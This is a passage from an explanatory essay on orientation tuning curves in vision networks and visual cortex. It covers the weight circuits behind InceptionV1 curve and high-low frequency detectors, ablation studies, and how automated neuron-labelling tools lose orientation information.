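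The link to high-low frequency detectors depends on the two parts preferring different levels of detail. In about 77% of neurons, the part that responded to any piece of texture preferred finer patterns than the fixed part. To test whether this made the neurons sensitive to boundaries, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with different stripes. The models predicted that 99% of neurons would respond most to a patch containing a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in stripe width for 39% of neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred patches with a single pattern of stripes.

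Ding and colleagues conclude that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is real, and more convincing because their search did not assume that such neurons existed. But the live tests mainly confirm the two-part structure, while the evidence for a preference for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns comes from the models' predictions. The predicted effect was also weak in ordinary photographs, where the median correlation between the response and the fineness of the pattern was 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

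The match is also inexact. A high-low frequency detector responds to a smooth or blurry area on its coarse side, whereas the mouse neurons need a specific pattern there. In the mouse neurons, the texture also contributes more than this fixed pattern. Removing the pattern from the best image left 74% of the response in live recordings, while removing the texture left only 33%. Many of these neurons may therefore be closer to texture detectors that prefer a particular pattern beside the texture than to detectors of a contrast between two sides.

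A stricter test would use the drawings from the InceptionV1 experiments. If mouse V1 has a family like the one in mixed3a, each neuron's response should peak at one angle as a boundary between fine and coarse patterns rotates, and these peaks should together cover the full circle.

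## Whether a tuning curve shows how a unit works and what it is for

Someone who calls a unit "orientation-tuned" may mean that its response depends on the angle of the stimulus, that the network computes the response in a particular way, or that later layers use it to represent angles. A tuning curve is direct evidence only for the dependence on angle. Two units can have the same curve even if their responses are computed differently, and later layers may not use much of the variation in either response.

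Researchers can check claims about how a unit in InceptionV1 works and what it is for by reading the weights into and out of it. Olah, in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), describes this as first understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a large weight from one unit to another is uninformative until someone knows what the lower unit responds to. An account of a unit's mechanism therefore depends on descriptions of the units below it, including their tuning curves, and any mistakes in those descriptions carry over.

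### The weights behind a curve detector

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of the simpler curve detectors in mixed3a to each mixed3b curve detector. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid trace a curve at that orientation, with small negative or zero weights around them. The mixed3b detector is therefore excited by a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one.

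The weights along the curve are negative when the two units prefer opposite orientations. When the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the units align better.

A small calculation shows what the negative weights can do to the echoes of the mixed3a curve detectors, their weaker responses to opposite curves. Let r(θ) be a tuning curve with a single peak of height 1, and suppose that two early units with opposite preferences each have an echo a fifth as high as the main peak:

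e₀ = r(θ) + 0.2 · r(θ − 180°)

e₁₈₀ = r(θ − 180°) + 0.2 · r(θ)

A later unit that computes max(0, e₀ − 0.2 · e₁₈₀) has no echo, because the two small terms cancel and leave 0.96 · r(θ). A unit that computes max(0, e₀ − e₁₈₀) has no echo either, and its tuning curve is practically the same apart from its height. The two later units respond differently when a patch contains both curves, as it might if it contained a whole circle. The table assumes that the early units' responses to the two curves add up.

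| Weight from the opposite unit | Preferred curve alone | Opposite curve alone | Both curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

When the preferred curve and its opposite are shown together, one unit responds as strongly as it does to the preferred curve alone, and the other doesn't respond at all. An ordinary tuning curve can't distinguish the two units because it is measured with one curve at a time. A plot of pre-activations would help, since the opposite curve alone gives 0 in the first unit and −0.8 in the second. In this respect 3b:379 is more like the second unit, because its pre-activations for opposing curves are strongly negative.

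The weights also show that the ten detectors have similar tuning because they use similar circuits. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. From one detector to the next, the preferred early units change and the spatial pattern of weights turns by the same angle. If T is a rotation that takes each unit to its rotated counterpart, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

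The weights between an early unit and a later one depend on their relative orientation, not the particular angles, so someone who understands one detector's circuit understands most of the others. Joint tuning curves alone couldn't show that the circuits are similar, because unrelated circuits could produce similar curves.

Olah and colleagues chose the four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example is tidier than the family as a whole. Each detector also has many smaller weights that this account leaves out.

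### Orientation from inputs that have none

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, get their orientation tuning differently. They could in principle combine earlier units that already prefer an angle, as curve detectors do, or place two kinds of unoriented input side by side. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the weights to determine which they do.

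Most of the inputs that unit 110 of mixed3a receives from conv2d2 fall into two groups. One group excites the unit from the left of its patch and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups supply the other high-low frequency detectors, in different spatial arrangements. One group responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones.

The researchers summarised each group as a single weighted combination of conv2d2 units, called a factor. They found the factors with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. They then tested both factors on drawings that contained one pattern and no boundary. The first factor responded to fine patterns and the second to coarse ones, and the patterns' orientation had little effect on either response.

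Some geometry shows how two such factors can produce an orientation tuning curve. Suppose the patch is round and the boundary runs through its centre. At each point on the fine side, the fine factor has value 1 and the coarse factor 0, and on the coarse side the values are reversed. The unit adds the fine factor and subtracts the coarse one over one half of the patch, and does the reverse over the other half. If the stimulus is Δ degrees from the preferred orientation, the two arrangements disagree over a share Δ/180 of the patch, so the average input is

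z = 1 − Δ/90

The input falls steadily from 1 at the preferred orientation to 0 at 90 degrees. If the network also subtracts a constant of 0.3, the half-width after the rectifier is 31.5 degrees. That is close to the 31 degrees of the earlier curve detector that stopped responding at 45 degrees, but this unit's inputs have no preferred orientation.

Some conv2d2 units do not fit this scheme neatly. Unit 181, for example, already responds to a contrast between textures, so it could pass its orientation on to a high-low frequency detector. If it did, its weights to mixed3a:70 should form a positive stripe down the middle of the patch, where the boundary would be. The weights have no such stripe, and the unit contributes much as the other fine-texture units do, perhaps because it responds more strongly to fine patterns.

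The clean split into two factors could also be partly due to InceptionV1's design, which passes these connections through a small number of intermediate channels. But the researchers found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, some of which lack this bottleneck, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

A model that closely matches a cortical neuron's responses may reveal little about the mechanism that produces them. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports on a 60-million-parameter network that predicts the responses of neurons in macaque V4. The researchers compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, that predicted the responses with comparable accuracy. The small models are much easier to analyze, and the researchers found that they share similar filters in their early stages. Accurate predictions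 don't establish whether V4 neurons compute their responses in the same way.

### A curve detector with hand-set weights

Reading an algorithm from weights takes judgement, because a reader can see order in a few large weights and dismiss the rest. The Circuits researchers tested their account by building curve detectors themselves. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed detectors for longer lines and early curves, which feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, positive weights lie along the shape the unit is meant to detect.

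In *Curve Circuits*, the artificial and natural detectors respond similarly to drawn curves. This is good evidence that the algorithm can produce this tuning, but weaker evidence that the natural units work the same way, since different circuits can have similar tuning curves. Showing how the natural units work requires examining the natural network's own weights, so it is best to use both kinds of evidence.

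The hand-built detectors don't reproduce the natural units' tolerance of colour and texture. Comparing the two on drawings reveals little about this difference, because the drawings show a curve's shape without everything that surrounds it in a photograph. The researchers have a better explanation of how the network detects a curve's shape than of how it does so in fur, glare or clutter. Replacing the natural units in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones is a more demanding test than comparing heatmaps, because the later layers then have to classify photographs using the replacements.

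Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, start from the trained network instead of an empty one. They score its parts and remove the less important ones, leaving a sparse subnetwork that preserves a chosen feature. This requires much less human judgement about which connections matter, but a person still has to explain what the remaining connections do. A subnetwork that preserves a unit's responses to one set of images also may not preserve them for another.

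### What later layers do with the response

Curve detectors feed into units that include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Many of these units do not need a preferred orientation of their own. For example, a large circle detector in mixed4a combines curve detectors of many orientations, each at the position where its curve would lie on a circle, and so uses their orientation tuning to detect a shape that has no orientation.

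The same curve detectors also feed units for what the Circuits researchers call evolutes, which are arrangements of curves facing away from a central point. A curve that bulges upwards is evidence for a circle if it lies above the centre, and for an evolute if it lies below. Its detector has the same tuning curve in both cases. How the next layer uses the response depends on where in the image it occurs, and an orientation tuning curve does not include position.

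Olah and colleagues describe a similar loss of orientation among colour units. The network combines several green-purple contrast detectors, each with a preferred angle, into units that respond to green surrounded by purple, or the reverse, at any angle. High-low frequency detectors get their orientation tuning from unoriented inputs. The weights behind the colour units form the same pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged, and combining the oriented inputs removes the tuning.

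High-low frequency detectors mainly help detect boundaries. The researchers ranked mixed3b units by the overall strength of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top 20 were involved in detecting boundaries. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345 also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

Boundary detectors like this one respond no matter which side is finer, because their weights from high-low frequency detectors with opposite preferences are very similar. In the geometric example, without the constant, the responses of two such detectors sum to |1 − Δ/90|, which is 1 at 0 and 180 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. The boundary detector therefore keeps only the angle of the boundary, while each tuning curve also shows which side is finer.

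High-low frequency detectors also count as evidence against a boundary in later units. Some of their weights into unit 3b:314, a double boundary detector, are strongly negative at particular angles. A change from fine to coarse there would suggest that an object had ended where it should continue in the pattern the unit detects. A high-low frequency detector's tuning curve doesn't show whether its response will count as evidence for or against what a later unit detects.

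Large weights to later units show that a unit can influence them, but not how much the network's final answer depends on it. Editing the network tests this more directly. According to Olah's slides, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. This links the unit's preferred direction to a specific failure, which an overall drop in accuracy wouldn't do.

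Researchers can also extract useful information from a unit that the network barely uses. *Curve Detectors* describes a prototype tool that uses the curve family to trace curves in photographs. The tool shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that InceptionV1 relies on it to classify images. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) discuss the same gap for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes tend to pick out highly selective units as the most important. Hayne and colleagues tested this by ablation, which means removing or silencing units, and present their results as falsifying the causal relevance of such methods.

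### The dispute over class selectivity

The best-known dispute about whether selective units matter concerns categories of image, not angles. Meta AI (2020) defines class selectivity as a neuron's preference for a specific type of image, such as pictures of cats. The usual index resembles the orientation selectivity index:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit can score high on one kind of selectivity and low on the other. Suppose a curve detector's average activation is 1.2 for clocks and 1.0 for everything else. Its class selectivity is only 0.09, even if its orientation tuning is very narrow. A dog detector that works at every angle would have high class selectivity and a flat orientation tuning curve.

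In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated units and measured how much accuracy fell. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's class selectivity was almost unrelated to the effect of ablating it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on photographs, removing highly selective channels lowered accuracy no more than removing unselective ones. They also found that networks that generalise better to new images depend less on single units.

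*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that connects this work to neuroscience, concludes that units critical to a network's computation were as likely to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning. "Tuning" here means tuning to classes, so the conclusion doesn't apply directly to orientation. Where Morcos and colleagues found a negative correlation between class selectivity and importance, it came mostly from the early layers, which fits well with oriented units being important. Edge and curve detectors are common in those layers and help recognise many classes, so they would tend to have low class selectivity and could still be important. The experiment didn't measure orientation tuning, so this is only a possible explanation.

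In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou and colleagues object to judging a unit's importance by overall accuracy. In one of their examples, removing a unit selective for beds hardly changed overall performance. They argue that removing a unit can have a much larger effect on accuracy for specific classes. If a test had 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit cut accuracy on beds from 80% to 30%, that drop would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

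A test of curve detectors would have the same problem. Most photographs contain many cues besides a curve at one angle, so silencing a single detector might have little effect on overall accuracy even if some circle detectors depended heavily on it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out other weaknesses of ablation. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Several units may also share a property, so removing any one of them has little effect. Ten overlapping curve detectors could easily be redundant in this way.

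Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead, adding a term to the loss function that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, and measured how well the resulting networks classified images. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Accuracy fell significantly when they encouraged even slightly more selectivity than networks normally learn.

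Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combinations of units with the highest class selectivity and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. This suggests that the penalty didn't just spread the selectivity over combinations of units. But a network could satisfy the penalty and keep all its curve detectors, because a unit can respond about equally to every class and still be sharply tuned to angle.

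The dispute is now about when selective units matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) argues that they play a special role early in training. If so, ablating them in a trained network could miss their main contribution.

### Removing orientation-selective units

In *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018), Jumpei Ukita reported that ablating orientation-selective units in the lower layers of image classifiers substantially reduced their accuracy on new images. The contrast with the findings on class selectivity is plausible, because an early unit that detects edges at one angle can help a classifier recognise almost any object.

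Morcos and colleagues found that ablating units in early layers did more damage than ablating units in later ones in all three networks they examined. An oriented unit in an early layer might therefore seem important partly because of where it is. A fair test compares it with less selective units in the same layer. Even then, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which later computation depended on the angle.

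In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) connect tuning to the recognition of rotated objects. They trained networks on some objects in many orientations and others in only a few. Training on more of the first group made the networks better at recognising the second group in new orientations, but only when those orientations were rotations of a familiar view within the image plane. They hypothesise that neurons tuned to features shared by both groups make this possible, and present data that support the idea. These neurons could help a network recognise a tilted object even if they have no simple orientation tuning curve for lines or curves.

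## What is lost when a tuning curve is put into words

A large network has too many units, and an SAE too many features, for anyone to read a separate plot for each. Researchers who catalogue them usually give each one a label of a few words, and since 2017 they have increasingly used other models to write the labels. A label is easier to search for and share than a plot, but for a unit tuned to orientation it can leave out most of what the plot shows.

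### Four descriptions of one unit

The invented curve detector from the earlier examples responds to a curve θ degrees from its preferred orientation with strength exp(4(cos θ − 1)). Someone could describe it with the label "curve detector", the phrase "curves within 45 degrees of this orientation", a formula with a preferred orientation and a width, or a plot of its tuning curve. The table shows what response a reader of each description would expect after rotating an image away from the preferred orientation.

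| Description | Rotated 30° | Rotated 60° | Rotated 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Curve detector" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Curves within 45° of this orientation" | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Formula with a half-width of 34° | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Plotted curve | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The first row is based on a literal reading of the label. A rotated curve is still a curve, so the label gives no reason to expect the unit's response to change. The Circuits researchers use "curve detector" to mean a unit that responds to curves in a preferred orientation, but a reader who finds the term in a list of units can't tell which orientation that is.

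The second description is correct that the unit does not respond after half a turn. But its sharp boundary is artificial, because the unit's response falls only from 0.33 at 44 degrees to 0.29 at 46.

To use the third description, the reader has to turn the half-width h into the constant k of the formula exp(k(cos θ − 1)). Setting the response at h to one half gives

k = ln 2 / (1 − cos h)

which is about 4 for a half-width of 34 degrees. The formula and the plot agree here only because the formula defines the unit. If a real unit also had an echo a fifth as high as its main peak, its response after half a turn would be 0.20, and only the plot would show it.

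### How scores treat the missing information

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each method compares two lists of numbers. In the first, a_i is the unit's activation on image i. In the second, c_i records whether, or how well, the description fits that image. One common score is the correlation between the lists:

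s = (1/N) Σ_i (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the averages, and σ_a and σ_c are the standard deviations. The next table shows this score for the invented unit. Each test image contains one curve, and the curves' angles are spread evenly around the circle.

| Description | Correlation with the true response |
|---|---|
| "Curve" | Undefined, since the prediction never varies |
| Within 45° of the preferred orientation | 0.92 |
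| Within 45° of an orientation 30° away | 0.65 |
| Within 45° of an orientation 90° away | −0.27 |
| The formula | 1.00 |

Omitting the orientation or getting it wrong lowers the score a great deal, while omitting the gradation in the response lowers it by only 0.08, even though a yes-or-no description discards every difference among the curves the unit responds to. To detect that loss, a tester would have to use only rotations within 45 degrees, where the true response ranges from 0.31 to 1 and the yes-or-no prediction stays constant.

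The choice of test images can also hide the fact that a description omits orientation. Suppose only one image in ten contains a curve, and the unit doesn't respond to the rest. The bare label "curve" then scores 0.53, and the description with an angle scores 0.94. Someone who tested only the bare label might conclude from the 0.53 that the label was roughly right and the unit somewhat noisy.

Other scores can be the same whether or not the description includes the orientation. Researchers often show people the images that most activate a unit and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, the share of strong activations that the description covers. In their example, a unit responds to pets, and the labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall. "Curve" and "curve at this angle" would tie for the same reason.

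Another score takes the average activation on images that fit the description and subtracts the average on images that don't. It is biased toward descriptions that are too narrow. For the invented unit, "within 10 degrees" scores 0.82 and "within 45 degrees" scores 0.67, even though the wider description has the higher correlation (0.92 against 0.59). Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by randomly deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones to see whether the scores changed. Only five passed, including correlation and intersection over union. Recall and the difference in averages failed.

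### Labels from a list

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks each unit's label from a fixed list. It marks the image regions where the unit is strongly active and compares them with regions that carry labels such as an object, a part or a material. It then assigns the label with the highest intersection over union, which is the area where the unit is strongly active and the label applies, divided by the area where at least one of these is true.

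The output can include an angle only if the list contains one, and it can't include the width of the tuning curve. The Circuits researchers found that the labels were often a poor fit for units in mixed3b. Many units that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors only weakly matched some other label, often an object that such an early layer seems unlikely to detect. Unit 372 best matched cats, but it appears to detect left-pointing whiskers.

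The two descriptions of unit 372 lead to different predictions for a mirror-image photograph. The mirrored animal is still a cat, but its left-pointing whiskers now point right, so a detector for left-pointing whiskers should respond elsewhere in the picture or not at all. A whisker detector should also score low for "cat". If whiskers cover a twentieth of a cat's area and the unit is active only there, its intersection over union with "cat" is 0.05.

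CLIP-Dissect, published by Oikarinen and Weng in 2022, replaces the hand-labelled regions with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Its users can supply any list of words, including "upward-facing curve". But according to the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, it scores whole images instead of regions. Most photographs contain curves at several angles, so "upward-facing curve" would be true of many of them, whether or not that curve caused the activation. CLIP would also have to distinguish the angles, but as *Letting the neural code speak* points out, models of this type tend to pick up objects and scenes instead of precise geometry.

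### Sentences written from the strongest images

MILAN generates its descriptions without being restricted to a fixed list of words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced it, mentions orientation among the features that people had found by hand and presents MILAN as the first automated method to identify such features at scale. Some of MILAN's descriptions include an orientation, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

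The method starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, with a mask over everything except the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. It then searches for the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

where E is the set of masked images. The first term favours descriptions that a person would be likely to give of those regions. The second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any unit. To estimate both probabilities, the researchers collected 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks.

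The first step discards gradation, because the method treats every region above the threshold alike. It also discards the tuning width. If only angle affected the invented unit, the top 1% of its activations would all come from curves within 1.8 degrees of its preferred orientation, and a unit with twice the tuning width would yield the same images. The strongest images can also suggest the wrong noun, such as "clock" for 3b:379.

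The researchers evaluated MILAN by scoring how close its descriptions were in meaning to those written by people. It scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Such a score may be high even when the angle is wrong. If people described a unit as detecting "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines", the phrases would be close in meaning but would give conflicting predictions of the unit's response. Suppose the unit prefers horizontal lines and its tuning curve has the same shape as the invented unit's, but repeats every 180 degrees. As a line rotates, a prediction based on the description "within 22.5 degrees of the diagonal" would correlate with the unit's response at −0.27.

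The annotated units include the first layers of AlexNet and ResNet-152, where oriented edge detectors are common. The main results don't separate these units from the rest, so they don't show how often MILAN gets an angle right.

### Systems that run their own experiments

A tuning curve is the result of an experiment, but the methods above use only existing images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model that writes short Python programs to test a unit. It can find the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly, generate new images from a text prompt, edit them, and revise its hypothesis based on the resulting activations. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to an image of a horse.

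MAIA could in principle measure a tuning curve, since rotating a picture takes one line of Python. But its designers don't describe a rotation tool, and they ask it for a written description followed by a short label. The image generator would be a poor substitute for a drawing program, because Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes fails to follow instructions much simpler than "draw an arc turned by 30 degrees".

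Their tests included units from the first convolutional layer of ResNet-152. For each description, a language model wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should be neutral, such as "a Venetian mask" and "a red bus" for a unit described as detecting masks. A contrast this large shows whether the noun in the description is right. If the description of a curve detector gave no angle, the images would show curves at assorted angles, and these would still activate the unit more than a field of flowers would.

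Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another is present. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. Each neuron's activation is a detector's confidence that the concept is present, so none of the three designs has a response that declines steadily with angle. An artificial curve detector with a known preferred orientation and width would be simple to add.

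Cost has limited the use of such agents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 to describe 100 neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 with MAIA. At that price, describing the 768 features that Gorton's SAE found in one branch of mixed3b would cost about $500. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for thousands of SAE features but affordable once a selection step leaves only a handful. *Beyond Top Activations* compares several describers, but only on late layers, where simple orientation tuning is less common.

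Later systems do more to check their own output. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that tests its explanation on new images with and without the proposed attribute, and starts again if the explanation fails. It looks for attributes that a classifier relies on, such as a corporate setting when recognizing suits, and doesn't aim to measure tuning. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) constructs images from a proposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds. This check could expose a wrong angle if the images were accurate enough, but finding the tuning width would require images at a series of angles.

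### Keeping the numbers but losing the angle

Many current methods still compress a feature into one sentence. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a model up to five of a feature's strongest examples and asks it to complete "this neuron activates for ..." without hedging. A second prompt asks whether each test example matches the description, yes or no. The sentence could mention an angle, but yes-or-no answers give no extra credit for describing a graded response.

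*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) keeps the gradation in a feature's activations. Its pipeline gives a language model captions of image patches, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asks for an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to simulate the feature's activations. But the captions in its examples describe grass, sky and feathers in general terms. If a caption mentions "a mix of short and long blades" but not their direction, the model writing the explanation cannot tell that the feature responds most strongly to upright blades, however precise the activations are.

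None of these methods compares units to find rotated copies, so none can show that a unit belongs to a family. Short labels may reveal membership by accident. If a describer labeled all ten mixed3b detectors "curves", a search for that word would find the whole family, but it wouldn't show how the detectors are ordered by orientation.

Nobody appears to have tested MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, MAIA or the later systems on InceptionV1's curve detectors, or on any other network units chosen for their known orientation tuning. Such a test would take little work, because the preferred orientations are already known and anyone can redraw the stimuli.

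### A test on cortical neurons

The closest existing test, *Letting the neural code speak*, used digital twins of 438 macaque V1 neurons to find the 15 photographs that should excite each neuron most. A vision-language model captioned the photographs and summarised the captions as a description of the neuron. The researchers then generated new images from the description and used the digital twin to predict the neuron's response to them.

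The descriptions correctly mentioned oriented edges, stripe widths and contrast, but they often didn't specify the orientation, even though the captioning instructions requested precise orientations. The researchers added a search that rotated, resized and shifted each generated image to maximize the predicted response. After the search, the response to the best image exceeded the 95th percentile of responses to natural photographs for 96.1% of the neurons, compared with 8.1% when the same search started from random photographs.

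The difference is good evidence that the words identified the right kind of stimulus, but not that they identified the angle, because the search could have found the angle without them. A score taken before the search, or after a search that excluded rotation, would show whether the words identified the angle too.

Another result fits this reading. The researchers measured how similarly the neurons responded to the original photographs, then how similarly they responded to images made from the descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. If two V1 neurons with different preferred orientations are both described as "oriented edge", images made from that description will tend to obscure the difference between them.

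*Letting the neural code speak* leaves open whether the problem lies in language itself, in the models' training text, or in their ability to see and draw angles. Language itself seems the least likely cause, since "an edge 30 degrees clockwise from vertical" is an ordinary phrase and anyone with a protractor can draw that edge. The researchers also noticed that newer models gave better spatial descriptions, which suggests that part of the problem is temporary.

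### Equations as descriptions

A model can also describe a tuning curve with an equation. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* recounts how a team had a language model write programs to fit the tuning curves of real neurons. Each prompt contained earlier programs, their scores, and plots of where they had missed the data. In 45 minutes, the system tried a few hundred equations at a cost of $8.25. The best was a Gaussian tuning curve with a few changes, the most important of which was to replace the exponent 2. Leaving out the other changes, one can write it as

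r = exp(−ln 2 · (|d| / h)^p)

where d is the distance from the preferred orientation, h is the half-width and p is the new exponent. The abstract *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* reports that p was close to 1 for V1 data and that the equation consistently fitted better than the classical ones. With p = 1 the curve comes to a sharp point at the peak, and it falls more slowly far from it. For a half-width of 34 degrees, the response 60 degrees from the peak is 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary Gaussian.

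Two curves can therefore agree on preferred orientation and width and still differ by more than a factor of two. The shape of the peak also matters for the whole population. *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* starts from a conflict between direct measurements, which suggest that the population code has many dimensions, and the usual smooth tuning curves, which imply few. A verbal summary such as "tuned to vertical, moderately broad" omits the shape of the peak, so a reader could not detect this conflict from it.

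### Words and curves together

Unlike a tuning curve, a description in words can cover stimuli outside the experiment. The invented unit that responds to curves and to car fronts has a clean orientation tuning curve, but a describer that looked at the photographs that activate it most strongly would probably mention the cars. Words can also explain a puzzling curve, as "tops of cups and pans" does for 4a:406. How much it helps to mention an extra stimulus depends on how common that stimulus is. The table gives correlations for the curve-and-car unit when 10% of images contain a curve at a random angle.

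| Description | Cars in 10% of images | Cars in 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| "Curves or car fronts" | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Tuning curve alone | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| "Curves within 45° of this orientation, or car fronts" | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Tuning curve plus "car fronts" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loose phrase is much better than the exact curve when cars are common, but worse when they are rare. Adding one angle to the phrase supplies most of what it lacked. A sentence with an approximate angle may well be enough for a quick catalogue, but explaining how a later unit could distinguish two nearby angles requires the slope of the curve, which the sentence doesn't contain.

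A combined entry for a real unit could name the stimulus, give the preferred orientation and half-width with the radius used to measure them, list any other effective stimuli, and link to the plot. Testing the entry would take varied photographs for the words and a fine series of rotations for the numbers. An agent like MAIA could produce both parts of the entry by rotating the strongest images in 5-degree steps, which takes 72 versions of each image and no image generator. None of the published agents appears to do this routinely.
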